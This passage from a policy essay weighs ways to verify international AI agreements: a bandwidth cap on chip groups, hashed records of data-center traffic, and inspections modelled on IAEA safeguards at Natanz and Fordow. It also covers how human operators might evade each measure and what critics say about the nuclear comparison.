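Inspectors would not have to identify every job if the cluster network made large training jobs impractical. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a cluster into groups of 128 chips. Chips within a group would keep their fast links, at 400 gigabits per second or more. Traffic between groups, or between a group and the outside world, could not exceed 1 megabit per second in each direction. Ordinary Ethernet cables are at least a thousand times faster.

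The cap relies on gradients being larger than text. The following table shows how long some transfers would take for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

| What one group sends or receives | Size | Time at 1 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming text for one second of inference | 85 KB | 0.7 seconds |
| One image | 1 MB | 8 seconds |
| One compressed training update | 8.1 GB | 18 hours |
| One full set of gradients | 810 GB | 75 days |
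| The finished model | 810 GB | 75 days |

Under the network limit, text still gets through in time, but training almost stops. Ordinary training of this model needs a full exchange of gradients about every six seconds. Even if the groups used the methods that Scher and Thiergart allow for, which send less data, they would want to exchange a compressed update about every 10 minutes, and sending each one would take 18 hours. Training would be roughly a hundred times slower, which is the purpose of the limit.

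An operator could also try splitting a model's layers across groups. For a very deep model spread over 128 groups, Scher and Thiergart calculate that the cap would allow 12.5 tokens per second. Compressing the traffic a hundredfold would raise this to 1,250, still about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training run.

At the limit in the last row of the table, loading a model would take 75 days, which is too long for honest operators. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose adding a physical switch that allows full speed at set times, perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 gigabits per second, the model would load in about 16 seconds.

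The groups could cheat by training separately for 48 hours, then exchanging complete updates while the fast link was open. At the speed of Meta's run, they would take nearly 28,000 training steps between exchanges. The experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite used no more than 500, so the resulting model might be poor, but nobody has shown that it would be. A switch that allowed fast transfers only into a group would be safer, because each group's updates would still have to leave at 1 Mb/s.

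The cap of 1 Mb/s may also be too tight for efficient inference. At the speed LMSYS reported for DeepSeek's model, 128 chips would take in about 1.8 megabytes of text per second, 14 times the cap. If the operator compressed each token to one bit, this would fall to about 105 kilobytes per second, just under the cap. Otherwise, inspectors would have to raise the cap, which would also make training easier. Services that handle many images or videos would need a different arrangement. Scher and Thiergart present 1 Mb/s as an illustration and expect any real cap to change as training methods change.

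The cap is attractive mainly because inspectors could check it without seeing code, weights or users' data. The operator would declare how it had grouped the chips, and inspectors would compare the cables with that layout, inspect the network equipment and point cameras at the switches. They would also have to rule out hidden links. A 500 Mb/s radio link, about as fast as a 5G phone connection, could be enough for training, so Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each group of chips in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. They think the whole system could be ready in less than two years.

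The JCPOA used a similar method at Fordow, where Iran had to remove the pipework that let cascades work together. In both cases, the operator keeps its machines but loses some of the connections between them. The cap has a similar weakness, since an operator whose government left the agreement could easily restore the fast links. Scher and Thiergart mention the American withdrawal from the JCPOA as an example of this kind of political change. The cap also would not stop a cluster from generating text for reinforcement learning, because that work needs no fast links between groups.

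### Recording what enters and leaves

A third proposal would leave the network at full speed and make a record of its traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for a device that sits on the links between a data center and the outside world. The device computes a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of all the data that passes through. Changing even one character of the data produces a different hash.

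The device sends only the hashes to the inspectors, while the operator stores the data. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random and ask for the corresponding data. The operator supplies it to a secure facility, which checks that it matches the hash and then reruns the computation to see whether the declared model produced that answer. The operator cannot invent a harmless record afterwards, because its hash would not match the one the inspectors already hold.

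Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fiber, gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the operator can confirm that they receive only hashes. The device itself rewrites unused parts of each data packet and sends packets on a fixed schedule, because an operator could otherwise hide messages in the padding or timing.

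Inspectors would need to check only a sample. If a fraction p of the records is false, one random check misses the false ones with probability 1 − p, and k checks all miss them with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.1% of the records are false and inspectors check 3,200 at random, the chance that they find at least one false record is 1 − 0.999^3,200, or about 96%. The chance is about the same whether there are a million records or a trillion.

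A sample of 3,200 checks is not enough if the false share of the records is smaller. Cankaya and colleagues consider a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, with about 200 bytes of packaging around every token. Its traffic would be roughly 80 gigabytes per second, or 6.9 million gigabytes a day. If the operator disguised an 810-gigabyte model as answers to users and sent it out in one day, the model would make up about 0.012% of that day's traffic. If all records were the same size, 3,200 checks would have a 31% chance of finding part of the model. Inspectors would need about 27,000 checks to bring the chance back to 96%.

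An operator could also hide information in genuine answers. When a model runs twice on the same request, small rounding differences can change a word, so inspectors have to tolerate some mismatches. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits of data per token. In the cluster above, that would be 40 Mb/s, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that always gives exactly the same answer to the same request would remove the need to tolerate mismatches, and Cankaya and colleagues note that DeepSeek has released some.

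The device records only what crosses the boundary of the data center, so it would not directly detect a training job, in which gradients travel between chips inside. If the operator then served the new model to users, inspectors who reran the queries on the declared model would get different answers. But an operator could keep the model inside and send out only a few valuable results. An enrichment monitor on the product pipe at Fordow would also have missed the new connections in January 2023. Cankaya and colleagues are working on taps for the links between chips, which would help, as would a speed cap, since it acts inside the building.

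As of June 2026, nobody had tested the complete device. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second. Faster equipment exists for many of the device's functions. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

### Natanz and Fordow compared with a data center

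The following table compares the evidence inspectors had in Iran with what they might have under these proposals.

| | Enrichment plant | Data center |
|---|---|---|
| Declared baseline | A DIQ describing the pipes and modes of operation | A register of chips and cables, plus a constantly changing list of jobs |
| Speed of a change | Within a day at Fordow, by Iran's account | Software can reassign machines every night |
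| Innocent changes | Cylinder changes are routine, but new connections are rare | Routine, because of users' daily habits, broken chips and new models |
| What a seal can fix in place | Valves, pipe joints and stored centrifuges | Cables, network switches and server cases, but not software |
| What an inspector can see | How the pipes connect | How many chips there are and how the cables connect |
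| Traces left afterwards | Uranium particles | Logs and hashes, if someone arranged to record them |
| Secrets at risk | Centrifuge designs and plant layouts | Model weights, code and users' data |

A large training job takes months to finish, which makes the speed of a change less of a problem for inspectors. If they visited at random times, once a month on average, the chance of at least one visit during a 60-day job would be about 86%. At an enrichment plant, they would have to visit every five days on average to have the same chance of being there during a change that lasts ten days.

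A data center operator could stop a forbidden job when inspectors arrived. Centrifuge plants usually have to let inspectors into the hall within two hours, which leaves little time to rearrange pipes. In the same two hours, a data center operator could save the job's progress, load an ordinary model and start answering users' requests. At Fordow, inspectors found the new connections five days after the change because the pipes were still in place. Unannounced visits to a data center would work that well only if inspectors also had a continuous record that the operator couldn't alter, or if the forbidden job needed cables that took days to remove.

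Declarations are harder to use when operators often reconfigure their clusters for innocent reasons. DeepSeek moved machines from inference to research and training every night, and inspectors could not investigate 365 changes a year at every data center. An operator could instead declare a range, for example that up to 400 chips will do training between midnight and 8 a.m., and inspectors would respond only to activity outside it. But inspectors learn less from broad declarations, as the IAEA found at Fordow after Iran declared that its two IR-6 cascades could run either separately or together.

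The biggest difference between inspecting enrichment plants and data centers is in the traces left behind. Enrichment leaves uranium particles that inspectors can collect later, even if nobody planned to. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no obvious equivalent for AI. A training job leaves files and logs, but the operator can delete them. Inspectors would therefore have to install recording equipment before a violation, and if it failed for a month, they could not fill the gap by taking swipe samples afterward.

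### Do the nuclear lessons carry over?

Baker makes the most detailed case that nuclear inspections are a useful precedent for AI. He examined what governments objected to in nuclear negotiations and asked whether AI inspections would be harder to accept. On secrecy, he points out that states let inspectors and cameras near sensitive centrifuge designs, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. During New START inspections, soft covers hid the design of the warheads while inspectors counted them. He also roughly estimates that inspecting AI chips would cost about the same as nuclear inspections, or less.

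Baker argues that a weak system would be worth building first. Nuclear inspections began with research reactors and expanded to all of a country's nuclear facilities. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had secretly come close to making nuclear weapons, partly in buildings next to ones they had been visiting. Governments then gave the IAEA stronger powers to look for undeclared sites. According to Baker, the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failure.

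The precedents are good evidence that governments will sometimes let foreign inspectors into very sensitive buildings, but weaker evidence that the inspectors would learn enough. Inspectors can count warheads while covers hide the designs, but at a data center the code they need to check is itself the secret. Baker acknowledges that nuclear arms control offers no obvious precedent for checking how somebody uses software, and his optimism depends on engineers developing ways to do this without exposing secrets. The network tap is one such attempt, but it is still only a design. The speed cap avoids the difficulty by limiting something inspectors can see.

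Governments may also fear that inspections would help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their bases despite this fear. But both countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, has cited attacks on its plants as a reason to keep inspectors out. A country with a few important data centers and no strong deterrent might refuse inspections for the same reason.

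AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the nuclear comparison altogether, for three reasons. First, AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear technology has few. Second, nuclear weapons need plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments can keep from others, but no AI input is as easy to control. Third, a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, whereas AI becomes more valuable by degrees.

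The second reason is the most serious for anyone planning inspections. The AI Frontiers article cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, and argues that better algorithms could reduce the need for the most advanced chips. If an operator can train a powerful model on smuggled chips in an undeclared building, inspecting the declared ones will not stop it. Baker and colleagues concede that no fixed limit on computing can last indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced models while governments prepare defenses against what those models can do. This is reasonable, but an AI agreement would need frequent revision, whereas the amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb has hardly changed in the IAEA's lifetime.

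IAEA inspectors know how quickly they must detect a problem because they can estimate how long an operator would need to produce 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. No comparable amount of computation separates a harmless model from a dangerous one, so governments would have to choose a threshold, and inspectors could check only whether an operator had crossed it.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that no such measurement can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. This is a strong reason not to expect inspectors to certify that a model is safe. It is a weaker objection to having them detect large training jobs, because they can measure power and network traffic.

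Other critics object more generally to using the IAEA as a model for AI regulation. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue that comparing AI with nuclear weapons distorts the debate about regulating it. In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, Stewart (2023) accepts that the agency's safeguards give confidence about declared plants and material, but doubts that they suit AI. Governments could accept both arguments and still borrow particular methods, such as declaring a change in advance or sealing a connection.

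Data center inspections would also depend on access, as the agency's do. An article in Lawfare argues that anyone proposing an "IAEA for AI" must take account of the agency's difficulties in countries such as Iran. In June 2026, after Iran and the United States had signed an interim deal, Grossi said that inspections of the enrichment sites were "going to happen", perhaps within days (Yamaguchi and Gambrell, 2026, *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites*, Associated Press). Five months later, Iran still had not let inspectors into the bombed sites. A data center operator who kept inspectors out for that long could finish a large training job and copy the model elsewhere.
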